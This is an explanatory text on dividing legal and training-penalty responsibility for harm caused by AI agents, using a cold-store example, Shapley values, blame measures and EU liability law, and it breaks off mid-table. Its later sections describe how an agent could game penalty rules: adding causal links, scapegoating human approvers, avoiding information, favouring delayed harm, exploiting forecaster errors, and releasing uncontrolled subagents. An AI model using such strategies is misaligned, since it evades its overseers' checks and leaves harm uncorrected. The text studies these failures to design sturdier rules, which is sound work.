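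Even then, the court would need to find a person or company to pay. If the developer deliberately rewarded the agent for write-offs to sell replacement medicine, the developer's own intention is enough for section 33 to apply, without any theory of what machines intend. If the developer set that reward by mistake, the agent's aim is evidence of a careless or defective design. The developer would then be liable only as far as the ordinary rules for carelessness or defective products allow, unless courts decided to attribute the agent's intention to the people behind it.

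## Dividing responsibility among several causes

Most of the tests so far can leave several parties answerable for the same loss. The developer of the cold-store agent, the company that used it and the manager who followed its advice could each have saved the medicine. An *apportionment rule* determines how much of the loss each must bear.

### What the injured person can collect

Suppose a patient takes weakened medicine from the cold store and suffers harm worth 200,000. Under *comparative fault*, the court assigns everyone involved, including the patient, a percentage of the fault based on how badly they behaved. If it assigns 30% to the developer, 50% to the cold-store company, and 20% to the patient for ignoring a notice to return the medicine, the patient can recover at most 160,000.

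Under *several liability*, each defendant pays only its own share. Under *joint and several liability*, the patient can collect the whole 160,000 from either defendant, who can then recover the other's share through a claim for *contribution*. If both defendants can pay, each ends up paying its own share under either rule. The table shows what happens if the company is bankrupt and pays nothing.

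| | Several liability | Joint and several liability |
|---|---|---|
| Developer pays the patient | 60,000 | 160,000 |
| Patient's uncompensated loss | 140,000 | 40,000 |
| Developer's worthless claim against the company | 0 | 100,000 |

The choice therefore mainly determines who bears the risk that a responsible party can't pay. An AI agent can never pay, so if a court used several liability and assigned the agent a percentage of the responsibility, the patient would lose that part of the award.

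Joint and several liability still requires percentages, because the defendants have to divide the damages among themselves. The quarter of the damages that Chapman had to pay for the doctor's death was a contribution of this sort. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, also describe a plain joint liability, under which a defendant who pays everything has no claim against the others. Bruno Deffains, in an introduction to a reissue of their paper, explains that under the French rule, parties at fault contribute according to the gravity and causal role of their conduct. If nobody was at fault, the parties contribute according to causal role, or equally if causal role doesn't settle the shares.

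### The European Union's new directive

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), counts software as a product. It applies to products placed on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to bring their national laws into line. The original wording, which appears in the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products* (2024), covered products marketed "after 9 December 2026". The old directive continues only for products marketed before that date, so neither directive would have covered a product first marketed on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 changed the wording to "after 8 December 2026".

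Under Article 12, two or more businesses that are liable for the same damage can be held jointly and severally liable. Suppose the developer built the agent on another company's model, and a defect in that model led to the bad advice. If a court treated the model as a component of the agent, the patient could claim full compensation from either company. The company that paid could then seek recourse from the other under national law. A small software maker, however, can agree by contract that the manufacturer using its component will not seek recourse from it.

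Under Article 13, a manufacturer's liability to the injured person does not shrink because someone else's act also helped cause the damage. The recitals published by the Council of the EU give the example of somebody exploiting a security flaw in a product. In the cold-store case, if the agent was defective, its developer could not reduce the patient's compensation by pointing to the manager's carelessness, although it might recover something from the manager's employer afterwards. The patient's own fault could still reduce the compensation.

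The company could not use the Directive to recover the value of its stock, because only natural persons can claim and the rules exclude property used exclusively for professional purposes. The Directive also leaves each business's share of the liability to national law.

### Two formal measures

Chockler and Halpern define an act's degree of responsibility as $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that would make the act decisive. In their main example, a candidate wins an election 11–0. Five other voters would have to switch before any one vote became decisive, so each voter has a degree of responsibility of 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive, so each of those voters has a degree of 1.

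The six winning voters' degrees add up to 6, so they are not shares of a single whole. The degrees do seem to match how people assign responsibility. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Gerstenberg and Lagnado tested the measure on groups playing a triangle-counting game. It predicted participants' judgments of responsibility better than either a simple but-for model or a model based on the size of each player's error.

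The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, does produce shares. Let $v(S)$ be the loss that the parties in a group $S$ would have caused without the others. Imagine that the parties join one at a time in random order, and charge each of them for the loss that its arrival adds. A party's Shapley value is its average charge over all possible orders:

$$x_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{(s-1)!\,(n-s)!}{n!}\,\big[v(S)-v(S\setminus i)\big]$$

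Here $n$ is the number of parties and $s$ is the number in $S$. In 1985 Young proved that this is the only rule that satisfies three axioms:

- Efficiency: the shares add up to the whole loss.
- Symmetry: two parties who add the same amount to every group pay the same.
- Monotonicity: if the amounts a party adds do not fall, its share does not fall either, whatever happens to the other parties' contributions.

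Suppose $n$ parties all acted. If every act was necessary for the loss, each passes the but-for test, so $k=0$ and each party's degree of responsibility is 1. The loss appears only when the last party joins, and each party is last in $1/n$ of the possible orders, so each Shapley share is $1/n$. If any one act would have been enough, the other $n-1$ acts would have to change before a given act became decisive, so $k=n-1$ and each party's degree is $1/n$. The loss now appears when the first party joins, so each Shapley share is again $1/n$.

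| Structure | Degree of responsibility | Shapley share |
|---|---|---|
| All $n$ acts were necessary | 1 | $1/n$ |
| Any one of the $n$ acts sufficed | $1/n$ | $1/n$ |

The degree of responsibility distinguishes a party who could have prevented the loss alone from one who couldn't, but the Shapley value does not. When all the acts were necessary, the two measures resemble the two parts of joint and several liability. Each party's degree is 1, much as each defendant owes the victim the full amount, and the Shapley value divides responsibility among the parties, much as the defendants then share the cost. The comparison fails when any one of the $n$ acts would have been enough, because each party's degree falls to $1/n$ but a court could still make one defendant pay in full.

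### The agent, the manager and three approvers

The power failure in the cold store was also necessary for the loss, but counting it as a party would assign a third of the loss to nobody, so it is better to treat it as a background condition. If the manager would have left the alarm on without the advice, the loss required both the advice and the manager's act. Each then has a degree of responsibility of 1 and a Shapley share of 50,000. If the manager would have silenced the alarm anyway, the manager's act alone was enough, and the manager's share is 100,000.

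Nobody knows which kind of night it was, but there is about a 92% chance that the advice made the difference, so the agent's expected share is 45,833 and the manager's is 54,167. The agent's share is half the charge that matched the risk its advice added. As a training penalty, it would average 2,750 a night instead of 5,500, so an agent that gained 3,000 from the advice would still give it.

Suppose instead that the agent's proposal goes to three approvers, and a program silences the alarm if enough of them agree. All three agree, the power fails and the stock spoils. Without the proposal, the program would not have silenced the alarm.

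| Approvals required | Agent's degree | Each approver's degree | Agent's Shapley share | Each approver's Shapley share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | 1 | 1 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Two | 1 | 1/2 | 50,000 | 16,667 |
| One | 1 | 1/3 | 75,000 | 8,333 |

When one approval is enough, the agent's arrival completes the harmful combination unless the agent comes first in the order, which happens a quarter of the time, so its share is 75,000. If each of the four could silence the alarm alone and all did so, both measures would give each of them a quarter.

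Requiring more approvals raises each approver's share, which seems right because each then has a veto. It also cuts the agent's share from 75,000 to 25,000 for the same proposal, although the agent's degree of responsibility stays at 1.

### Harm that grows in stages

Dehez and Ferey (2013), in *How to share joint liability*, applied the Shapley value to the problem courts face in dividing liability among several people who caused a loss together. Their later paper focuses on harm that builds up in stages, as when a driver injures a pedestrian and a doctor then worsens the injury.

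Suppose the agent itself silences the alarm in the cold store, and 60,000 worth of stock spoils. A technician finds the warm freezer and carelessly leaves the remaining boxes on a bench, which spoils another 40,000 worth. The technician would never have moved the boxes if the freezer had stayed cold.

Ferey and Dehez set two limits on an acceptable division. Nobody should pay less than the damage they would have caused alone, or more than the damage they added to what the others would have caused. They apply the same limits to groups. The agent must therefore pay between 60,000 and 100,000, and the technician between 0 and 40,000. The Shapley value gives 80,000 and 20,000. With three stages of damage $d_1$, $d_2$ and $d_3$, it gives

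$$x_1=d_1+\tfrac12 d_2+\tfrac13 d_3,\qquad x_2=\tfrac12 d_2+\tfrac13 d_3,\qquad x_3=\tfrac13 d_3.$$

Everyone whose conduct was necessary for a stage is responsible for an equal share of it. This follows from John Harsanyi's more general result that the Shapley value splits the extra effect of each possible group equally among that group's members. Dehez (2015) explains this result in *On Harsanyi Dividends and Asymmetric Values*.

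If a court thinks the technician behaved much worse than whoever deployed the agent, it can give the parties unequal weights. If it charged the technician three quarters of the second stage, for example, the technician would pay 30,000 and the agent's side 70,000. Ferey and Dehez show that in staged cases any set of weights produces a division within the limits, and that any such division corresponds to some set of weights. They argue that this matches the procedure in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, in which a court first divides the damage by causation and then divides what remains by responsibility.

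The limits contradict each other under overdetermination. If the manager silences the panel and a technician independently unplugs the siren, each would have caused the whole 100,000 alone, and neither adds to the harm the other would have caused. Each would therefore have to pay at least 100,000 and at most nothing. The Shapley value still gives 50,000 each, but this division can no longer be justified by saying that nobody could object to it under these limits. Ferey and Dehez acknowledge that their results for simple simultaneous harms would change in such cases.

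Other economists have applied the same approach to competition law. In *Responsibility for Cartel Damages*, Napel and Welter (2022) argue that the Shapley value is the best way to divide the compensation cartel members owe according to their relative responsibility.

### Blame within a team of agents

*On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic, 2021) studies teams of agents that act repeatedly towards a shared goal. It measures a team's failure as the gap between the best expected result the team could have achieved and the expected result of its actual policies. For every group of agents, it also calculates how much that group could have improved the result if the other agents had kept their policies. A blame rule turns these figures into a score for each agent.

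One proposed requirement for a rule that divides blame among agents is *performance monotonicity*, which is meant to reward good behaviour. If an agent switches to a policy that does at least as well for the team, and the other agents' policies stay the same, its blame should not rise. The Shapley value does not meet this requirement.

The cold store shows how. Suppose the manager always silences the alarm, so the expected loss is 10,000 a night. The agent can hire a guard for 8,000 who will certainly save the stock. The ideal would be for the manager to leave the alarm on and for the agent to hire nobody, at no cost. These are the amounts of blame that the agent receives under three rules:

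| | No guard | Guard |
|---|---|---|
| Total cost to the company | 10,000 | 8,000 |
| Agent's blame by Shapley value | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| Agent's blame by marginal contribution | 2,000 | 0 |
| Agent's blame by average participation | 2,333 | 1,333 |

Hiring the guard saves the company 2,000 but quadruples the agent's blame under the Shapley value. Half of that blame depends on how well the agent's choice suits the actual manager, and half on how well it would suit an ideal one. The guard is the best choice with the actual manager but would waste money with a careful one.

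*Marginal contribution* is the improvement the agent could have made by itself. Triantafyllou and colleagues designed *average participation* as a compromise. It takes the improvement each group could have made, splits it equally among the members who matter, and then averages over all groups. It satisfies a weaker version of performance monotonicity, which applies as long as the set of agents who matter stays the same.

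They also prove that no rule can satisfy performance monotonicity together with efficiency, symmetry and *invariance*, the requirement that an agent who could not have improved any group's result gets no blame. The conflict appears if the guard costs exactly 10,000. Without the guard, the manager could have avoided the whole loss and the agent could not have helped, so under invariance the agent gets no blame. With the guard, neither could have improved the result alone, so under symmetry and efficiency each gets 5,000 of the blame. But the company loses 10,000 either way, so performance monotonicity requires the agent's blame to be the same in both cases.

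Their experiments illustrate these problems. In one, an agent steered across a grid of hazards, and a second agent could override it but was penalized for doing so. The second agent decided when to intervene using an estimate of how well the first would steer. It should have received the least blame when that estimate was correct, and it did under marginal contribution and average participation but not under the Shapley value.

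In another example, four agents scored a point at each step if at least $m$ of them chose a particular action, and lost a point otherwise. None of them ever chose it. The *Banzhaf index* is a relative of the Shapley value that averages over groups of agents instead of orderings of them. The formulas give the following total blame, as a percentage of the team's avoidable loss.

| Agents needed to fix the problem | Shapley value | Banzhaf index | Marginal contribution | Average participation |
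|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50% | 400% | 100% |
| 2 | 100% | 150% | 0% | 73% |
| 3 | 100% | 150% | 0% | 33% |
| 4 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 7% |

Under marginal contribution, each of the four agents is responsible for the whole loss if any one of them could have fixed the problem alone, but none is responsible if two or more had to change together. Average participation never assigns more than the whole loss, but it assigns almost none of it when all four had to cooperate to fix the problem.

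Triantafyllou and colleagues also propose that investigators' uncertainty about how the agents behave should never increase an agent's blame. They name this requirement after William Blackstone, who thought it better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. In their tests, using a single best estimate of the agents' behaviour typically gave an agent too much blame. Assigning the lowest blame consistent with the evidence avoided this, but left more of the loss unassigned as the uncertainty grew.

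### Groups that could have coordinated

In the overfishing example, the group had a high degree of blameworthiness and its members had almost none. Friedenberg and Halpern (2019), in *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings*, address this by asking what the group could have done together and how hard that would have been. In their version there are 100 fishermen, and the fish die out if at least ten overfish. Even the group has little blame if the fishermen share no language and can't coordinate, but it has a lot if they could easily have agreed on fines.

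Friedenberg and Halpern adapt Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's measure to groups. For each way a group could have coordinated, they compare what happened with what would have happened, then discount the result by how hard it would have been to coordinate. The highest result is the group's blameworthiness. They calculate this for every possible group, and use the Shapley value to divide the blame of the group that includes everyone among its members. If the 100 fishermen are alike, each gets a hundredth of the blame.

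In one worked example, a committee of seven needs four votes to pass a good bill. Five members vote no and the bill fails. The first member thought each of the others had a 60% chance of voting yes, and that a group of $n$ members could raise everyone's chance by $5n$ percentage points at a cost of $100n$. Changing her own vote would have cost her another 2,000. The table shows what happens when one of these details changes.

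| Change from the first member's situation | Whole group's blame | Member's own blame |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.390 | 0.073 |
| Changing her vote would cost only 500 | 0.390 | 0.120 |
| Persuasion adds $3n$ points instead of $5n$ | 0.317 | 0.079 |
| Others have a 40% chance of voting yes | 0.560 | 0.125 |
| She votes yes | 0.157 | 0.022 |

In the third row, the group's blame falls because it could have achieved less, but the member's blame rises slightly. Her own vote may matter more if persuasion works poorly.

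The same method applies when each approver expects the others to approve. Suppose there are three approvers, and one approval is enough to silence the freezer alarm. Refusing alone would change nothing, so Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's individual measure is 0 for each of them. If all three could have refused together at no cost, they would have reduced the chance of spoiled stock from 0.1 to 0, so the group's blameworthiness is 0.1 and each approver's share is about 0.033. The result depends heavily on the cost of coordinating, which somebody has to estimate.

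### Splitting a penalty among robots

Rustagi and Saisubramanian (2024), in *Mitigating Side Effects in Multi-Agent Systems Using Blame Assignment*, use blame to train robots that do no harm alone but cause side effects together. For example, one warehouse robot can carry a large shelf through a narrow corridor without trouble, but several at once block the way for human workers. A central monitor has access to the joint penalty for each situation, and a method called RECON divides it among the robots so that each can plan separately.

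RECON compares the actual situation with similar ones in which only the relevant things under a robot's control are different. In the corridor it would change the size of the shelf a robot is carrying, but not the robot's location. If $R$ is the current joint penalty, $R^*$ the largest possible one and $R_i^{\min}$ the lowest that robot $i$ could have achieved, the robot's score and its part of the penalty are

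$$b_i=\tfrac12\big(R^*+\epsilon+R-R_i^{\min}\big),\qquad B_i=\frac{b_i}{\sum_j b_j}\,R,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Robots that could have done more to reduce the side effect pay more.

But a robot that couldn't have reduced the penalty still gets a share of it. Suppose the current penalty is 10, which is also the maximum, and one of two robots could have reduced it to 2 while the other couldn't have reduced it at all. Their scores are 9 and 5, so their shares of the penalty are 6.4 and 3.6. The constant $R^*$ in the formula keeps the scores positive, but it also makes the shares more equal and violates the invariance axiom.

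The method still consistently produced lower side-effect penalties than two existing methods in three simulated settings (underwater sampling, a kitchen and a warehouse), even when only half of the robots changed their plans. With 100 robots, the calculation took from 4 minutes to nearly three and a half hours, depending on the setting.

Rustagi and Saisubramanian also tested RECON on two real robots making deliveries on a map where some side effects were unavoidable. The robots encountered side effects in 10.33% of cases with RECON and 40.33% with no penalty. An older method that compares each robot's behaviour with an alternative gave 38.86%, and one that accounts for the others in each robot's reward gave 46.83%. This version of RECON also learned to predict penalties in situations the robots had not yet encountered, so the blame formula may not account for the whole improvement. The robots'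 tasks were independent, and finishing them always took priority over avoiding side effects.

### Causal contribution, fault or ability to prevent

These rules base each party's share on different things. In the case of the misled manager, the agent described a second alarm that didn't exist. If the manager would otherwise have left the real alarm on, the advice and the manager's act were both necessary for the harm, so each side pays 50,000 under the causal contribution rule. The agent's developer or deployer should pay nearly everything under the fault rule. Under the ability-to-prevent rule, the split depends on whether one counts what the manager could physically have done or what the manager had reason to do.

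Ferey and Dehez combine causation and fault. Causation sets the limits on each party's share, and fault determines the division within them. This works well for staged harm, because it stops a court from charging the technician on the second shift for stock that had already spoiled. It helps much less when every act was necessary for the harm, because the limits for both the agent and the manager then run from 0 to 100,000 and only fault can determine the division. If all the parties took reasonable care, fault can't determine it either, and the French rule divides responsibility by causal role instead.

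The case for assigning responsibility by ability to prevent the loss is strongest when the purpose is to avoid the next accident. It is harder to defend as a rule about who owes money. An engineer who could have switched the alarm back on from home might have prevented the loss more easily than anyone, but may have had no duty to watch the freezer. An AI agent held responsible for everything it could have prevented would also become responsible for more as it became more capable, and would have a reason to take control of other people's freezers.

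The philosopher David Cooper rejected the assumption behind all these formulas, that a group's responsibility always divides into parts. Friedenberg and Halpern describe the analogy of a stew, whose taste comes from the combination of ingredients, so nobody can say how much each one contributed. They think Cooper would reject the efficiency axiom. A court can't fully follow Cooper, because someone has to pay the patient, but it could admit that an equal split is a convention that doesn't measure how responsible each party was.

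A designer has more freedom than a court. A court that made two defendants each pay in full would compensate the victim twice, but training penalties don't have to add up to the loss. If an agent and a second AI system that checks its proposals could each have prevented the spoiled stock, the designer can penalize each for the full 100,000, so that each has a reason to prevent the whole loss.

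## Which rules hold up when an agent works against them

Every rule so far sets a penalty for an act the agent has already chosen. But an agent usually has several ways to reach the same result, and if a rule penalises one of them less, reinforcement learning will push the agent towards it, because a smaller penalty means more reward. This can happen without the agent intending to cheat.

A designer wants the agent to reduce the harm it is held answerable for in some ways, such as by consulting an engineer who sometimes refuses. Doing so makes the medicine safer, so the agent should be held answerable for less. A rule fails when the agent can reduce the harm it is held answerable for without reducing the harm that occurs.

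### Buying distance

Suppose the power in the cold store is already off. If the agent silences the freezer alarm, stock worth 100,000 will certainly spoil. If it doesn't, the alarm will ring and somebody will save the stock. A designer who thinks that responsibility fades with distance charges the agent

$$100{,}000\times 0.8^{k},$$

where $k$ is the number of extra links between the agent's act and the alarm. The agent can add links at 5,000 each, for example by having one program call another. Every link works every time, so the medicine spoils however many there are.

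| Links added | Charge for the harm | Cost of the links | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 |
| 1 | 80,000 | 5,000 | 85,000 |
| 3 | 51,200 | 15,000 | 66,200 |
| 5 | 32,768 | 25,000 | 57,768 |
| 7 | 20,972 | 35,000 | 55,972 |
| 9 | 13,422 | 45,000 | 58,422 |

The seventh link lowers the charge by about 5,243, slightly more than the link costs, while an eighth would lower it by only 4,194. The agent therefore stops at seven, with a charge of about 20,970 and a total cost of about 55,970 instead of 100,000. The company still loses its medicine, and the agent has spent 35,000 on links that do nothing useful. The discount also weakens deterrence: if spoiling the stock brought the agent 60,000, the full charge would deter it, but with seven links it would make a net gain of about 4,000.

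If each link cost more than 20,000, the agent would add none, but links between programs are usually cheap. At 50 each, the agent would add 27 and pay about 1,590 in total. The discount also lets the agent avoid a larger share of the damage when the harm is greater. With links at 5,000 each, the agent would save nothing by adding links for a harm below 25,000, but for a harm of a million it would add 17 and pay about 107,500 in total, or 11% of the damage.

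A designer could refuse to discount links that the agent itself added. Someone would then have to decide which links the task needed, and the agent could still pick the longest existing route.

### Eight rules on the same night

The next table applies eight rules to this night. All of them charge the agent 100,000 if it silences the alarm directly, alone, and knowing that the power is off. The four middle columns show the charge if the agent changes one thing:

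- It adds seven links.
- It gets the manager, who would otherwise have left the alarm on, to silence it.
- It acts when three other parties are each certain to silence the alarm as well.
- It silences the alarm without checking the power, which it would then expect to be off with probability 0.1.

None of these changes saves any medicine. The distance discount and the cut-off at a human choice both start from the but-for charge. The two foresight rules charge the agent for the rise in expected loss when it acts. One uses the agent's own estimate, and the other uses the estimate of a separate forecaster that reads the power meter. The last column measures over-caution and is explained after the table.

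| Rule | Seven links | Manager does it | Three others do the same | Power not checked | Charge for a safer power supply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full charge by the but-for test | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 4,500 |
| Distance discount | 20,972 | 80,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 4,500 |
| Cut-off at a human choice | 100,000 | 0 | 0 | 100,000 | 4,500 |
| Agent's own foresight | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 10,000 | 0 |
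| Shapley share | 100,000 | 50,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 | 4,500 |
| Degree of responsibility | 100,000 | 100,000 | 25,000 | 100,000 | 4,750 |
| Full charge for every part of an actual cause | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 100,000 | 5,000 |
| Expected harm, outside forecaster | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 0 |

For the last column, suppose the alarm is broken, so the stock spoils whenever the freezer loses power. The grid fails on 10% of nights. The agent can move the freezer to a generator that fails on 5% of nights, independently of the grid. Moving it halves the expected loss, from 10,000 to 5,000, and the agent should do it.

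On 4.5% of nights, though, the generator fails while the grid is working. The stock would have survived those nights without the switch, so the agent pays 100,000 each time, an average of 4,500 a night. On another 0.5% of nights both supplies fail. Halpern's definition counts the switch and the grid failure together as a cause on those nights, which raises the average under that rule to 5,000. The degree of responsibility on those nights is one half. None of the rules that apply only after harm rewards the agent for the 9.5% of nights when the grid fails and the generator saves the stock. An agent under these rules would need some other reward of about 4,500 a night before it made the store safer.

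Under the but-for rule, paying the agent 100,000 for each rescue would correct this exactly, since the credits would average 9,500 and leave a net gain of 5,000. But the agent would then have a reason to arrange emergencies. The two foresight rules avoid the problem because they compare whole distributions of outcomes, and the switch lowers the expected loss.

#### Redundant causes

The most serious failures are in the column for three other parties, where five of the eight rules charge the agent nothing because the stock would have spoiled anyway. This is less troubling if the agent alone wants the alarm off and waits for a night when others will silence it, because its act then adds no harm. It is much worse if all four parties reason the same way. Four copies of one model, each able to predict that the others will do as it does, could each silence the alarm and be charged nothing for a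 loss of 100,000.

A developer can deal with this by treating copies of a model as a single party and asking what would have happened if none of them had acted. Anthropic's advice to imagine 1,000 users behind one message treats repeated requests in a similar way. This approach doesn't help when the four agents belong to different companies.

Shapley shares and degrees of responsibility both charge each of the four parties 25,000. These charges cover the whole loss, but a party that gains 30,000 from a silent alarm will still go ahead. With nine other parties, a gain of just over 10,000 would be enough.

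#### Other people

A rule that stops holding the agent answerable once a human makes a choice fails completely when the agent can ask someone to approve its actions. The agent can scapegoat that person, which is easy when people do what it recommends. The same rule can also make the agent tiresomely over-cautious. Asking for confirmation has no downside for the agent and removes all its responsibility, so it will ask the manager to approve everything. A manager who has already clicked "yes" forty times that evening is unlikely to read the next request, so the approvals stop protecting anybody.

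Shapley shares give the agent a reason to add approvers whose consent is required, since each one reduces the agent's share. Some of that reduction is deserved if each approver refuses one bad proposal in ten, but none is if they all approve everything.

#### Not looking

If its estimate is accurate, an agent charged by its own estimate does better over many nights by reading the meter, even though leaving it unread can cut the charge for this night from 100,000 to 10,000. Suppose a silent alarm is worth 15,000 a night to the agent. Without reading the meter, it silences the alarm every night and keeps 5,000 after the charge. If it reads the meter, it can leave the alarm on when the power is off and silence it without charge on the other nine nights in ten, for an average of 13,500 a night. The rule fails when the estimate is too low. An agent that expects the power to be off on only one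 night in 1,000 is charged 100 for silencing the alarm without looking, so it keeps 14,900 a night, more than it would average by reading the meter. Training will then teach it not to read the meter, and the medicine will spoil on one night in ten.

#### Charging every part of a cause

Charging every party in full for being part of an actual cause is the only rule in the table that holds up under all four changes, but it is also the least discriminating. In the column with three other parties, it collects 400,000 for a loss of 100,000. Outside the table, it would charge the bodyguard whose choice of drink could not have saved the victim, and an agent whose unused alarm code helped bring about a technician's decision. Because almost any message can become part of a cause, the rule gives an agent reason to tell people as little as possible. The rule also needs an agreed list of variables and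 a complete record, so an agent could still gain by acting where nobody keeps a log.

### Delay and the outside forecaster

Six of the rules penalize the agent after the harm has happened. In reinforcement learning this delay matters even if nobody is trying to exploit it, because most training methods give later rewards less weight. If each step reduces the weight by 1%, a penalty of 100,000 that arrives 500 steps after the act counts for only about 657 when the agent chooses. If the training run ends before the medicine spoils, the penalty counts for nothing. An agent trained this way will come to prefer slow harm to quick harm.

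Charging at the moment of action removes this advantage, provided that the forecast reaches far enough ahead. The outside forecaster is then the strongest rule in the table apart from redundant causes, but the agent will also choose its actions with the forecaster in mind. Suppose there are 20 ways to do a job, each actually adds 5,500 to the expected loss, and the forecaster's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 1,000. The lowest of the 20 estimates will average about 3,630. With 1,000 ways to choose from, it will average about 2,260. The agent can get this lower charge without knowing anything about freezers, just by learning which proposals' losses the forecaster underestimates.

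The designer could add a safety margin, but that makes the agent refuse useful work. Suppose an act adds 5,500 to the expected loss and is worth 8,000 to the company. If the forecaster doubled every estimate, the agent would be charged 11,000 for the act and wouldn't do it.

Comparing forecasts with results is a better check. If the forecaster keeps predicting 36 nights of spoiled stock in 1,000 and 60 occur, someone can correct it. This works for frequent losses but hardly at all for a disaster that might happen once. The forecaster must also get its information from a source other than the agent. If it relies on the agent's description of what the agent is about to do, the rule becomes closer to one based on the agent's own foresight, and the agent has one more reason to leave things out.

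### Handing the work to a subagent

An agent might also build or start another agent and leave the work to it. The first agent is still answerable under the but-for test, because starting the subagent is an act without which the harm would not have happened. Penalties that measure the agent's own abilities are much easier to evade. Stuart Armstrong showed how in *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated* (2020), using a gridworld where a robot has to reach a blue button. An attainable utility penalty applies when the robot becomes more or less able to reach a separate red button.

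A stepwise inaction baseline compares what the robot does at each step with doing nothing, so the penalty is zero at any step on which the robot does nothing. Once the robot has built a second one, it can stand still without penalty whatever the second robot does. Only the building could be penalized, and even that isn't as long as the first robot could still get to the red button as quickly as before. Simulating the future doesn't solve this in general, because the second robot may behave differently in the simulation than in reality.

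The other baseline, inaction from the start, restrains the second robot a little. In Armstrong's world, the short corridor to the blue button passes close to the red one, so the first robot must take a longer route to avoid a penalty. The second robot can use the short corridor because the penalty depends on how soon the *first* robot could reach the red button. The second robot would still trigger the penalty by pressing the red button, so the rule now restricts only pressing it, which is weaker than restricting the power to press it.

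This works only if the first robot gives up some control. If the second robot obeyed orders, the first could send it to the red button, so the second robot's position would count as part of the first's power. The penalty therefore favours releasing a system that nobody can call back over keeping one under control, which is close to the opposite of what a designer would want.

The designer also can't just add the subagent's abilities to the total, because someone would first have to define a subagent. Armstrong points out that it could be as simple as a boulder set rolling in the right direction, and it makes little sense to ask what would have happened if the boulder had decided to go south. The robot may not even need a subagent. If it could make itself unable to turn while walking, it could walk past the red button without ever being able to reach it. The penalty is weak because it depends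 on the agent's possible future actions, and the agent can make some of them impossible.

Penalties for *losing* power hold up better. If the first robot has to hand over its only pair of legs, it can no longer reach the red button itself, and an independent subagent can't make up for that without incurring the penalty another way. The companion summary *Subagents and impact measures* states that, in general, subagents let an agent become stronger than the penalty should allow, but not weaker. Armstrong judged that, with inaction from the start as the baseline, subagents would mostly neutralise the attainable utility penalty, but not relative reachability or a penalty based on a very long list of varied quantities.

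A charge for harm avoids this problem because it depends on what happens to the medicine, not on what the first agent could have done. The problem would return if a designer extended the cut-off at a human choice to cover choices by other AI systems, because the agent could then create as many intervening choices as it liked.

### Why exact shares weaken incentives

Shapley shares have another weakness, even if nobody adds people or links, because the shares must add up to the loss. The economist Bengt Holmstrom proved the relevant theorem, which is about workers who share what they produce, in *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982).

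Each of $n$ members, with $n$ greater than 1, chooses an effort $a_i$ that costs them $v_i(a_i)$. Together the efforts produce an output $x$. Nobody can observe the efforts, so each member's pay $s_i(x)$ can depend only on the total, and the payments have to use up exactly that total:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n}s_i(x)=x.$$

The team does best when its members' efforts maximise output minus everyone's costs. If that requires some effort from every member, then under standard assumptions about smooth costs and output, no sharing rule of this kind makes those efforts an equilibrium, because at least one member would gain by doing less.

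Border (2004), whose lecture notes *Moral hazard in teams* fill in the proof, begins with a quick argument. A member will choose the best effort only if they receive the full value of what a little more effort adds, so $s_i'(x)$ has to be 1 for each member. But the payments add up to $x$, so the slopes add up to 1, and with two or more members they can't also each be 1. Border calls this a "fake proof" because it covers only rules that have a slope, and somebody might design a rule with jumps.

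The full proof covers those too. Suppose output falls by a small amount $\varepsilon$. Nobody can tell who slacked, so each member's pay has to fall by enough to deter slacking. At the best effort levels, a member who slacks enough to lower output by $\varepsilon$ saves about $\varepsilon$ of effort, so each member's pay has to fall by about $\varepsilon$. The total pay of all $n$ members would then have to fall by about $n\varepsilon$, but there is only $\varepsilon$ less to share out.

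The same thing happens when the parties share a loss. Suppose an agent and a second AI system that checks its proposals can each take a precaution that costs 6,000 and cuts the chance of losing 100,000 by 10 percentage points. Each precaution saves 10,000 on average, so it is worth taking. But if the two split any loss equally, each would spend 6,000 to save itself only 5,000, so neither takes the precaution. An unequal split can't lead both to take it, because one of them must bear half the loss or less. If the designer charges each of them for the whole loss, both take the precaution.

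The theorem covers rules that depend only on the total. A court that can see who was careless may do better by making that party pay. Shapley shares also depend on who did what, but they still leave the incentive too weak when two parties' acts were both necessary for the harm. Either party could have prevented a loss of 100,000 by refraining, but would have saved itself only 50,000.

Border ends with a solution called breaking the budget, which allows the team to throw money away. The team can then pay each member a fixed bonus when output reaches the best level and nothing when it falls short. Each bonus can be larger than that member's cost of effort while the total stays below the value of the output, so everyone has a reason to work. Holmstrom saw running this scheme as a job for a principal outside the team, and as a reason why firms with separate owners might do better than partnerships.

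The designer of a training penalty is already in the principal's position, because the penalties on different systems don't have to add up to the loss. But if two systems are each penalized for the full amount of a 100,000 loss, together they would give up as much as 200,000 of reward to keep it out of the record. Penalizing each system for the full loss therefore requires better monitoring than dividing the penalty between them.

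### How people respond to such gaps

All this assumes that agents find and use the gaps, as people do in laboratory experiments. In *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber had some participants repeatedly share money with a recipient, either directly or by hiring an agent to decide for them. When agents made the decisions, recipients got significantly less, and in many cases close to nothing. According to Bartling and Fischbacher's account of the study, the person who hired the agent felt less responsible, and the agent felt they were only carrying out orders.

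In *Shifting the Blame*, Bartling and Fischbacher (2012) measured how much blame shifts when someone delegates a choice. They put students in Zurich into groups of four. The first player could divide 20 points fairly, with 5 for each person, or unfairly, with 9 each for the first and second players and 1 each for the other two. The first player could also leave the choice to the second. One of the other two players could then spend a point to take up to 7 points away from others. In a variant with different students, the first player could leave the choice to a die that picked the unfair split 40% of the time.

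| How the unfair split came about | Points taken from the first player | Points taken from the second player |
|---|---|---|
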